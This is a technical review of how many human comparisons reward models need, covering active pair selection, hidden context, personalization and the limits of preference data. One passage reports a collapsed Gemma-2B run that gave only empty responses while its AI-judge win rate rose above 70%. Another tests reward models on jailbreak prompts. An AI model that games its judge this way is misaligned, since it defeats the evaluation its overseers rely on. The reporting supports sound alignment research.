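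The final model puts every pair in the right order with probability at least 1 − δ. The main term in the number of comparisons is proportional to ρ\* times logarithmic factors, where ρ\* is the square of the smallest value the design formula can reach. A problem with clear preferences therefore needs fewer comparisons than one with many near-ties. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. Zhao and Jun also proved a lower bound on the number of comparisons any method needs. If no true score difference exceeds 3, ρ\* is at most about 2.8 times the corresponding quantity in that bound, so the algorithm's main term is close to optimal apart from constants and logarithms.

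The remaining terms are much less favourable. For 10,000 pairs with 4,096 features and 95% confidence, the formula for the first round alone gives more than 500 billion comparisons. The guarantee describes how a problem's difficulty depends on its near-ties, but it can't be used to plan how many comparisons to collect for a real reward model.

For practical use, Zhao and Jun propose a simpler greedy rule. The learner asks about the pair with the largest value of

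(half the width of the plausible range) − |estimated score difference|.

The first pair above scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the second scores 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the learner selects the second for comparison.

They compare this greedy rule with a G-optimal one in a case with *d* pairs that differ on separate features, where every score difference is 1 except for one of size ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the greedy rule needs *d* + 1/ε² comparisons, while the G-optimal rule needs *d*/ε² because it keeps collecting comparisons on every pair until the result for the ε pair is clear. With 1,000 pairs and ε = 0.1, the greedy rule needs 1,100 comparisons and the G-optimal rule needs 100,000.

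Much of this advantage depends on the goal. A learner who accepts either answer for the near-tie could stop after roughly 1,000 comparisons with either rule. Zhao and Jun want every pair in the right order because a reward model should also distinguish between second-best responses. They don't say how much getting every pair right improves a language model trained with that reward model.

### Results with recorded human answers

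Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contain people's actual choices. They left a Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters unchanged and trained only a linear layer on top of it. Each method chose 50 pairs at a time and then received the recorded answers.

The greedy rule predicted new answers more accurately, on average over 50 runs, than all five alternatives, which included random choice, Das and colleagues' rule and a D-optimal rule. The D-optimal rule did well early on but improved little later. *Uncertainty sampling*, which picks the pair with the smallest estimated score difference, started slowly but eventually almost caught up. The greedy rule combines these two approaches: the first part of its formula favours poorly understood features, and the second favours near-ties.

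A better reward model should also choose better responses. Zhao and Jun had another language model write eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, let each trained reward model pick one, and scored the picks with two larger reward models. Reward models trained with the greedy rule picked higher-scoring responses than those trained with any alternative at all three budgets. But some confidence intervals included zero, and the advantage over the D-optimal rule was comparatively small.

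A test with artificial preferences shows the danger of looking only for near-ties. Of its 100 pairs, each described by 15 features, 40 had close scores and differed very little from one another in their features. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on these 40 and gathered too little information about the rest. After 20,000 answers, it had established the order of far fewer pairs than the other methods. For this test, Zhao and Jun used a practical version of their design algorithm that began with 75 comparisons. At 95% confidence, the theoretical version would have begun with at least five million.

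### Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

The formulas above work for linear rewards. For larger networks, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used an *epistemic neural network*, which produces many reward estimates for the same response. The estimates tend to agree where the comparisons provide good evidence and to differ elsewhere.

For each prompt, a small Google model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 responses, and the learner chose two of them for comparison. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested four ways of choosing:

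| Method | How it chooses the two responses |
|---|---|
| Passive | At random |
| Boltzmann | Prefers high scores, ignoring uncertainty |
| Infomax | Picks the pair on which the estimates disagree most |
| Double Thompson sampling | Draws two of the estimates at random and takes the favourite response of each |

They measured the quality of a reward model by having it pick the best of several new responses from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling reached high quality with far fewer comparisons than passive choice, and did better than the other two methods. Infomax may use comparisons to measure exactly how bad a poor response is, while double Thompson sampling concentrates on responses that could be the best, much as a dueling-bandit learner looks for a winner.

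All the answers came from a simulated judge, not from people. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's data scored each response. The experiment then drew each answer at random, using the Bradley–Terry model to turn the scores into probabilities. It used the same judge to measure the final quality.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a Gemma model with nine billion parameters and 200,000 varied prompts. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the learner chose the pair, out of 120 possible pairs, with the greatest disagreement between 100 small networks. For one prompt, which asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A learner that picks pairs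 at random will often ask people to choose between two versions of the same answer.

With fewer than 20,000 answers, this method matched a standard one that used 200,000. The answers again came from a simulated judge, this time based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Choosing the comparisons explains only part of this tenfold reduction. The standard method compared only responses from the original language model, whereas the new one updated the model after every 64 answers, so that later comparisons were between better responses. Updating the model this way did much better than the standard method even with randomly chosen pairs, and choosing the pairs brought a further large improvement. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active selection for language models at two to five times.

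They also predict that a million answers would achieve as much as a billion with the standard method. This projection extends the standard method's curve to 5,000 times the largest number of answers they tested.

Das and colleagues tested their own rule on smaller models. With GPT-2 and film reviews, a reward model trained on about 250 selected pairs was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random pairs. A program that classifies reviews as positive or negative supplied the answers. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and Anthropic's data, the language model trained on selected pairs won 60% of contests against the one trained on random pairs. For this experiment, they built a pool with 56% near-ties, compared with 43% in the source data, to show the importance of careful selection. The result may therefore overstate the benefit in an ordinary pool.

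### Choosing prompts by preference variance

Some prompts may not be worth any comparisons. Nearly all responses to "Are you an AI assistant?" are equally good, while responses to "How to hack a computer?" range from proper refusals to dangerous instructions. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li et al., 2025) measures how much the responses to a prompt differ by the prompt's *preference variance*. A language model writes several responses, and a reward model predicts the probability *p* that a person would prefer one to another. The preference variance is the average of (*p* − ½)² over all pairs of responses.

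If all the responses score the same, the variance is zero. If two of four responses score three points higher than the other two, it is about 0.14. The maximum is 0.25.

Guo and colleagues studied *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model without a separate reward model to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. They proved that the change a prompt can cause in one training step is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. The model can therefore learn little from a prompt with very low variance. Because the result gives only an upper limit, it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn anything useful from a prompt with high variance.

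In the experiments, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on a random half. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an AI judge, the advantage was 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points after correcting for length. The models were Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters) and Mistral (seven billion), each trained on two sets of prompts. A reward model chose the preferred and rejected responses.

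Selecting prompts by preference variance also beat selecting those with the largest gap between any two responses, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. Guo and colleagues write that this advantage grows when the reward model is less reliable. Their figures don't quite support this, since the advantage was largest with the middle one of three reward models.

Guo and colleagues got their most striking result on UltraFeedback, a data set with about 60,000 prompts. Training on the tenth of the prompts with the highest variance gave a corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full set and 24.8% before training. They describe the preference labels as human, but GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's ratings. The main comparison also lacks a model trained on a random tenth of the prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the selection and how much from training on less data.

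The method also needs a reward model before it can choose the prompts. The savings don't include the comparisons used to train that model.

### An experiment in which random pairs did as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the language model keeps writing new responses as it learns. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using sets of 10,000 examples on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 acted as judges.

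The selection rule first kept the prompts with the highest *entropy*, meaning those for which the language model's responses were least predictable. Among these, it chose the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implicit reward. In DPO, the implicit reward of a response depends on how much more likely training has made it.

The experiments covered 27 combinations of task, model and judge. Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of them and selected pairs in 10. In four of those 10, selected pairs led by at most two percentage points. In the other six, the models trained on random pairs had lost more than nine points on average in tests of general ability, which suggests that some of the runs had collapsed. Random pairs won in all six combinations judged by a version of GPT-5, by 3 to 19 points.

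Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model also took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the nine seconds for random pairs. The extra time isn't worthwhile when another model can label more pairs quickly and cheaply, but it may be when each answer requires a doctor's time.

Selecting pairs did sometimes keep a fragile model from losing general ability. With random pairs on the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 points with another. With selected pairs, it lost almost nothing. The three runs in each case differed widely, because some collapsed and others didn't. In one example of such a collapse, Gemma-2B gave only empty responses, while its win rate with the judge rose above 70%.

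The protection wasn't reliable. On the instruction-following task, with a different judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average with both selected and random pairs. On the same task, with the judge used for the 12.4-point loss, a Llama model lost nine points with selected pairs and gained one with random pairs. There may also be simpler ways to prevent collapse. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods also deteriorated after a while, and prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal.

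### Why do the results disagree?

The studies select very different pairs. Suppose 100 reward estimates make these predictions about the chance that a person prefers the first response:

| Pair | Predictions | Average | Do the estimates disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 50% | 50% | No |
| B | Half 10%, half 90% | 50% | Yes |
| C | All 95% | 95% | No |

Uncertainty sampling rates A and B equally because it uses only the average of the estimates. Infomax picks B because an answer there would show which estimates are wrong. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule would also favour B, since the plausible range for its score difference is wide and includes zero. A rule that selects large margins picks C, although all the estimates already agree on it.

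Oh and colleagues' rule chose comparisons with large margins, so by Zhao and Jun's argument it should help little. The rule's entropy step also doesn't measure uncertainty about preferences. A request for a poem has many possible responses, so the entropy is high even if the learner knows exactly which kind of poem people like. The study is good evidence against this rule but much weaker evidence against active selection in general. Oh and colleagues list testing only one rule as a limitation.

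But the rule can't be the whole explanation, because Guo and colleagues also trained on pairs with large margins and found a benefit. They compared high-variance prompts with a random half, and in both cases paired the best and worst of the responses generated for each prompt, so only the choice of prompts differed. Their responses came from a fixed model, while Oh and colleagues used responses from the model being trained.

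| Study | Model | What the rule looks for | Source of the answers | Result compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | GPT-2 | Uncertain score differences | Sentiment classifier | 250 pairs better than 2,000 |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Gemini Nano | Responses that may be the best | Simulated judge | Far fewer comparisons |
| Asghari and colleagues | Gemma, 9 billion | Disagreement between estimates | Simulated judge | Large further gain on top of online training |
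| Zhao and Jun | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Uncertain order | Recorded human choices | More accurate predictions |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama, 8 billion; Mistral, 7 billion | Prompts with varied preferences | Reward model | 0.2 to 3.4 points better |
| Oh and colleagues | Four models, 1.7 to 7 billion | Unpredictable responses, then large margins | Reward models and GPT-5 | Worse in 17 of 27 cases |

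Oh and colleagues suggest two other reasons for their result. Pretraining may have left these models with little to learn from comparisons, and the responses of a model in training may be so informative that random pairs are good enough. The second reason doesn't fit well with Asghari and colleagues' experiment, where the responses also came from the model in training but choosing the pairs still helped. However, that experiment also differed in using a separate reward model, more prompts and a selection rule based on disagreement, and no study has changed these one at a time.

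Researchers have most thoroughly tested which rule to use for choosing comparisons. Zhao and Jun, and Dwaracherla and colleagues, each compared several rules under the same conditions and found clear differences. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares dueling-bandit methods with common rules of thumb, and evaluates them by the reward model and the language model trained on the data.

Whether active selection helps also depends on how the learner estimates its uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active with random selection for five estimation methods. Active selection clearly helped with three. It didn't help with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of a network. With the paper's own method, the advantage was too small to rule out chance.

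There is some evidence that the benefit of choosing comparisons depends on the goal. In Zhao and Jun's study, the greedy rule's lead was less certain when they measured the quality of the chosen responses instead of the accuracy of predictions. Active selection may be easier when the learner only has to find the best of a few options. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, choose comparisons to learn which of several already trained language models should answer each prompt. Their method doesn't have to rank every possible response or train a language model. On three sets of evaluation data, it needed significantly fewer comparisons than sampling all pairs of models equally.

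The effect of the candidate pool is less clear. Asghari and colleagues showed that updating the language model improves the pool even when the learner picks pairs at random. Das and colleagues changed the share of near-ties but didn't report how their rule would have done with the original share. None of these experiments varied the pool and the selection rule separately, so they don't show when a good pool makes a selection rule unnecessary.

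The largest gap is that none of the experiments in the table had people answer pairs as the learner selected them. Oh and colleagues varied the judge widely, but every judge was a model. Zhao and Jun used previously recorded human choices, with one fixed answer for each pair.

Informative pairs may be difficult to judge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that choosing questions only for how informative they are can produce ones that are hard or unnatural to answer, such as a comparison between a very bad option and an irrelevant one. The simulated judges become less consistent when two scores are close, but they never get tired, skip part of a long response or give up. People in the Dutch health survey chose less consistently and quit more often when the pairs were harder.

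Such effects could cancel the savings. Suppose people are right 75% of the time on random pairs and 65% of the time on selected ones. By the repetition formula, a reliable answer takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons for a selected pair as for a random one. A selection rule that halves the number of comparisons with a simulated judge would therefore increase it with these people.

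## How many comparisons are needed when preferences vary with context or person?

Choosing informative pairs doesn't help if the answers depend on something the learner never sees. A reward model usually receives a prompt, two responses and a record of which one was preferred, but not who made the choice or in what situation. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual settings. No number of comparisons will reveal this preference unless the data record the situation, in which case a few are enough.

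Suppose this person picks the kind of answer that suits the situation 90% of the time, and 60% of the comparisons come from the car. The short answer then wins 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58% of all comparisons. A sample of 100 comparisons estimates this figure to within about ten percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 to within about one. But the reward model always scores the short answer higher, so it is right only 58% of the time, however precise the estimate is. If half the comparisons came from each situation, the two preferences would cancel out, and the person would seem to have no preference.

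Leaving out the situation also makes a clear preference look like a near-tie. By the repetition formula, it takes 235 comparisons to establish with 95% confidence that the short answer wins overall. With the situation recorded, ten comparisons per situation are enough to correctly identify the preferred answer in both.

### What a reward model learns when the context is hidden

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the situation, a person's identity or the instructions they followed. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an option to the others.

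The reason lies in the equation that holds once training has made the loss as small as possible. For every option *a*,

Σ_b *p*(*a*, *b*) = Σ_b σ(*s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*)) + *c* · *s*(*a*).

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of answers that favour *a* over *b*, *s* is the learned score, σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, and *c* is a small positive constant that comes from a penalty on large scores. The left side is proportional to the Borda count. The right side rises with *s*(*a*), so an option with a higher Borda count has a higher score.

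The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that every pair of options is equally likely to come up, and that the model can give any score to any option. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, so the theorem describes what a reward model tends towards as the data grow.

If some options come up more often than others, they count for more in the average. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how much this can matter in an example with two equally common types of people:

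| Response | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose response 3 makes up 2% of the responses in the data, and the other two split the rest equally. Direct preference optimization then ranks response 2 first. If response 3's share rises to 4%, it ranks response 1 first, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could change the ranking for 306 of the questions and the top choice for 136.

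Using Borda counts is often harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Borda counts rank options in the same order as average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every option. The two rankings can differ when one option matters much more to some people than to others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps students with low incomes. Suppose 80% of users are too rich to qualify and lose one point of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2 points, but users prefer the response without it in 80% of comparisons. If the poorer students gained only two points, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.4 points, but error-free comparisons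 would give the same results. They proved that no learning method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data.

They also studied hidden context in Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Some people had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but when a reward model is trained on both sets, its input doesn't include which question each person was answering. They tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get a harmful response. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful response higher for 4% of the jailbreaks, and one trained on both sets did so for 25%.

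Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that people judged similar responses by different standards. One of these models scored the harmful response higher on 13% of the jailbreaks when it used the low end of the range, compared with 32% when it used the average. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%, slightly below the standard model's 68%. The comparisons therefore contained evidence of a conflict, but not of its cause.

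### Telling the reward model the context

Another remedy is to make the context an input. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide the task into working out the context and judging the responses within it. Let Δ_c be the true difference in utility between two responses in the actual context *c*. Let Δ̂_c be the model's estimate for that context, and Δ̂_ĉ its estimate for the context *ĉ* that it has inferred. The error is then at most

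|Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

For the driver, a 90% preference for the short answer corresponds to a difference of 2.2. Suppose the model estimates 1.7 for the car and −1.7 for the desk. If it correctly infers that the person is driving, the error is just the first term, 0.5. If it wrongly infers that the person is at a desk, the second term adds 3.4, for a total error of 3.9. Comparisons with the context attached can reduce the first term, but the second also depends on how well the model identifies the situation.

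Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in matched pairs to train and test models' judgment within a context. Each pair has one prompt, two responses, and two contexts that reverse the preference between them, so a model that ignores the context can get only half of the examples right. The context is either a *criterion*, which states what matters in a response, or a *scenario*, which describes the user's situation. For instance, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should prefer the response about vitamins and history, while a student in a business competition should prefer the one about sales.

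Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model with seven billion parameters on about 34,000 examples, some of them from another data set. The table shows its accuracy on new prompts when it saw the context:

| Judge | Criteria | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model before fine-tuning | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Reward model after fine-tuning | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People, on 100 examples | 97% | 95% |

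Without the context, the fine-tuned model scored 51%. The examples are easier than real ones because Pitis and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to write examples on which people would agree once they knew the context. On another research group's context-dependent data, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 68% to 79%.

Inferring the context is harder. For 1,000 real choices from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 inferred a context from the prompt and the two responses. Adding this context raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77% to 78%. When GPT-4 was also given the response the person had chosen, accuracy rose to 91%, but a context inferred this way can reveal the choice that the model is supposed to predict.

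A description of the person can also serve as a context for many prompts. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo answer comparisons for each, and then had it infer the profile from some of the answers. The fine-tuned model's average accuracy was 53% with no profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two answers, 70% with one inferred from eight, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. Thirty-two answers therefore gave most of the benefit of knowing the profile, although these simulated users were probably more consistent than real people.

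### One answer from each person

Knowing who gave each answer doesn't help much if nobody answers more than once. Suppose a learner wants to know which of two responses, A and B, has the higher average score across a population. It can't tell the following two populations apart from one answer per person:

| | Everyone alike | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing A | 56.2% for everyone | 70% for four fifths of people, 1% for the rest |
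| Share of all answers that favour A | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Chance that one person chooses A twice | 31.6% | 39.2% |
| Average lead of A in score | 0.25 | −0.24 |

In the second population, B is better on average because a minority strongly prefers it. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with two or more types of people, anonymous comparisons can't in general reveal the ranking by average reward. The loss of welfare can be substantial. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved a lower bound on the welfare that any method loses in the worst case if each person makes one comparison, as described in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026).

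Two answers from each person are enough to tell these populations apart. The difference between the figures in the third row, 0.392 − 0.316 = 0.076, is the variance of people's chances of choosing A in the second population. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct direct preference optimization. The correction is approximate because two answers per person show only the average and spread of these chances, not their full distribution. A third answer would also show whether the distribution is lopsided, and each further answer adds a little more detail.

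In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) studied how many repeats are needed to rank language models by average utility when the smallest difference between two models is Δ. Estimating each person's utilities and averaging them takes on the order of 1/Δ² repeats for each person and task. The estimates are biased when there are few repeats, and adding more people doesn't remove the bias. Better methods need only on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats, and they proved that no method can improve on this.

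One method randomly decides how many of a person's answers to use, and gives more weight to later answers to make up for the people who stopped early. It usually stops after one or two answers. In simulations with five models, it used an average of 1 to 2.24 answers per person and task. The number of people and tasks needed still grows in proportion to 1/Δ², so the method needs both repeated answers and a large sample.

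Existing data sets weren't designed for learning how preferences differ between people. Aiyer and Shao point out that an early version of the Chatbot Arena data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Their theory also requires independent answers to the same question, which real people may not give.

If the learner knows the types, it can instead ask someone of every type about each pair. Shirali and colleagues proved that the average reward can then be calculated from the pairs on which all types agree. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a unanimous choice goes to the first response are *e* raised to the sum of the types' score differences. Suppose one type favours the first response by three points and another favours the second by one. The sum is two, so the odds are *e*² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. Dividing the exponent by the number of types gives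 the correct average lead of one point.

But these two types disagree about 71% of the time, and the method discards all of those answers. Shirali and colleagues also proved that, with more than three types, no consistent method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons can use the disagreements. Using them requires training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

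In a test with three simulated types of people, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium-length, a standard reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of pairs. Using unanimous answers raised this to 93.9%, but required many more answers per pair because the experiment kept drawing new ones until all three types agreed.

### Placing a new person with a few answers

Averaging is necessary when everyone gets the same language model. A personalized reward model instead needs to know what each person prefers, but training one from scratch for every person would take far too many comparisons. Most recent methods assume that people differ in only a few ways. The reward for person *i* is

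*r*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) = λᵢ₁φ₁(*x*, *y*) + … + λᵢ_J φ_J(*x*, *y*),

where *x* is the prompt and *y* the response. The *J* base scores φ are the same for everyone, and the weights λ belong to one person. One base score might measure how formal a response is and another how concise. A crowd's comparisons determine the base scores, after which a new person has to answer only enough questions to fix *J* weights.

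In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that using more than about six base scores brought little further improvement on PRISM, a data set of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They had supplemented this data with simulated answers. To choose questions for a new person, their method looks for the pair whose score difference is most uncertain, as Das and colleagues' rule does. With 15 questions chosen this way, it predicted preferences as well as with more than 40 random ones. A reward model trained on one person's answers alone needed about 25 times as much data.

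They also tested the method on 28 volunteers, using base scores learned from simulated users. Each volunteer answered 15 comparisons, and the system then adapted GPT-4o's responses to that person. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the adapted response to the original 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). None of these comparisons included a response adapted to somebody else, so part of the advantage may come from changes that most people would like.

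Fifteen answers can't describe a person in much detail. If each is right 75% of the time, they carry at most 2.8 bits, enough to distinguish about seven equally common types of people. With six weights and 15 answers, Zhu and colleagues' rate √(*d*/*n*) gives an error of about 0.63 in the score differences, ignoring constant factors. An error of that size can shift a predicted probability by 15 percentage points. Fifteen answers are often enough to identify the better response when the person has a clear preference, but not when the choice is close.

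Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use the same kind of model but require each person's weights to be positive and add up to one. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, build on it by using responses that nobody has compared. Their method estimates which of these responses a given person would like, keeps the confident guesses, and trains on them as if they were that person's answers. The table shows how well these methods predicted the choices of people who weren't in the original training data:

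| Study | Whose preferences | Comparisons per new person | One shared model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | PRISM participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Bose and colleagues | People judging summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Chatbot Arena users | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| Bose and colleagues | Simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |

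Studies with more comparisons per person didn't find larger gains from personalization, because they differ in how much people disagree and how good the shared model is. The ten-point gain on PRISM looks exceptional. On a part of PRISM selected for strong individual differences, Zhang and colleagues' personalized model scored 65.3%, only two points more than a shared one. On a similar selection from Chatbot Arena, it led by 5.5 points. Three earlier personalized models scored between 57% and 58% on both selections, well below the shared model.

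The results also depend on who runs the test. When Xu and colleagues applied Bose and colleagues' method to Chatbot Arena, it scored 78.4%, about the same as the shared model. Xu and colleagues' own method led by 2.9 points, which is about as large as the variation between runs. The evidence that a dozen answers improve predictions is therefore much weaker for real users than for simulated users.

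A system that only has to pick the best of a few existing options doesn't need to predict every preference. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), people made 5 or 10 comparisons to choose among 20 written responses, and 10 or 20 to choose among 40 images. The paper's method had an advantage with these participants, as it had with simulated users.

Other information can sometimes replace comparisons. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) ranks responses using a person's past reviews instead. On three sets of reviews, it did about as well as a leading method that learns from comparisons. But the test measured how closely the selected text matched a reference text, and people don't always prefer to read text that resembles their own writing.

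### Contexts as parents

A context in a reward model plays much the same role as a parent in a CP-net. The driver's preference about length has one row for the car and one for the desk. Pitis and colleagues' matched examples resemble the test questions used to identify a parent.

In a CP-net for outfits, a parent variable such as the jacket is part of the outfit, so the wearer has preferences about it too. A context such as driving is also a parent, but it isn't part of the response. The reward model therefore doesn't need to represent a preference for or against driving, and contexts don't create the cycles that make some CP-nets inconsistent.

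The larger difference is that a CP-net has a fixed list of attributes. Even if the list is long, a learner needs fairly few comparisons to find an attribute's parents or rule them out, as long as *k* is small. But preferences between responses may depend on the user's job, mood, deadline or country, or on something nobody thought to include. A language model can suggest contexts that might reverse a preference, as GPT-4 Turbo did for the matched examples. If none of those contexts reverses it, the learner still can't conclude the preference is unconditional.

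Contexts described in language also have no natural level of detail. "At work" can become "at work, writing to a client", and the client can become one "who is angry about a late delivery". Pitis and colleagues point out that more detail makes judging easier but inferring the context harder. At the extreme, the context could be "the preferred response is B", which makes the judgment trivial and inferring the context the whole problem. Their results fit this trade-off. Given the right context, the fine-tuned model scored 98.5% with criteria and 96.2% with scenarios. It scored 80% with profiles, which are the least specific of the three but apply to every prompt.

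People can say directly what a preference depends on, as in "keep it short when I'm driving". One such statement could replace the whole search for that condition, but in practice these statements have helped less than one might expect. When Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model the style requirements that PRISM participants had written, its accuracy at predicting their choices rose only from 62.4% to 64.2%. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulation of PRISM users, responses based on participants' own instructions beat the standard ones 62% of the time, while responses based on five comparisons did so 77% of the time.

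Few-comparison methods need so few comparisons partly because they leave out most of this conditionality. In Shenfeld and colleagues' model, the base scores can depend on the prompt, but a person's weights are the same in every situation. If one yes-or-no circumstance outside the prompt could change all six weights, the learner would have to find 12. Each additional circumstance would double that number, just as another yes-or-no parent doubles the rows of a table in a CP-net, so three circumstances would make 48 weights and ten would make 6,144.

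## Which errors remain however many comparisons are collected?

More comparisons average out random mistakes and reveal rare preferences. They don't fix errors that arise because two different sets of preferences lead to the same answers, or because people make the same mistake every time. Some of these errors come from hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. Others would remain even if the learner knew who had answered each question and in what situation.

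### Rewards that lead to the same answers

In the Bradley–Terry model, a person's choice depends only on the difference between two scores. A reward model could therefore add five points to every response to one prompt without changing its predictions, and no comparison between those responses would show whether the extra points belong there. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this ambiguity doesn't matter if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same decision. The five points do no harm when a language model chooses among responses to the same prompt, because every response gains equally. But they can do harm if a company uses the scores to decide which conversations a human should check, since a poor response with five extra points may outscore a good response to another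 prompt.

Error-free comparisons show only the order of the responses, not the size of the gaps between them. Three responses worth 3, 2 and 0 points produce the same answers as three worth 3, 1 and 0. A person who errs as the Bradley–Terry model describes would prefer the middle response to the worst one 88% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second, so repeating the comparison would distinguish the two cases. Skalse and colleagues proved that answers with such errors determine a reward more fully than perfect ones. The proof requires unlimited repeats and errors that follow the model exactly.

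Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that real data meet either condition. Most data sets contain only one comparison of each pair. People would also almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct health advice over dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements the same weight.

It has been proved that knowing which response people prefer on each prompt isn't always enough to tell which of two language models is better. For example, model A might avoid a serious medical error on one prompt, worth 100 points, while model B does slightly better on two other prompts, worth 0.2 points each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better by 99.6 points in total. If avoiding the error were worth only 0.1 points, B would be the better model, but the comparison results would be the same.

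A learner that could pick the best response to every prompt separately would never face this trade-off. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, study models that can't, because they don't recognise which prompts call for which approach. Suppose a model has to use one strategy for three prompts, with these utilities:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total | Comparisons won |
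|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

Standard training selects the direct strategy because it wins the most comparisons, even though the careful strategy has the highest total. Zhao and colleagues proved that any method that uses only error-free comparisons can fall short of the best total by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies.

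They suggest this is one reason why human comparisons have done little to teach models to check their own reasoning. In a test with 50 questions, mostly mathematics and logic, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro usually preferred a direct solution to one that went back over its steps when both reached the right answer. Because the judge was a model, the test is only indirect evidence about people.

### When no scores fit the answers

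People's choices may not follow the Bradley–Terry model at all. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that training then finds the scores *s* that minimise

Σ *w*(*a*, *b*) · D(*p*(*a*, *b*) ‖ σ(*s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*))).

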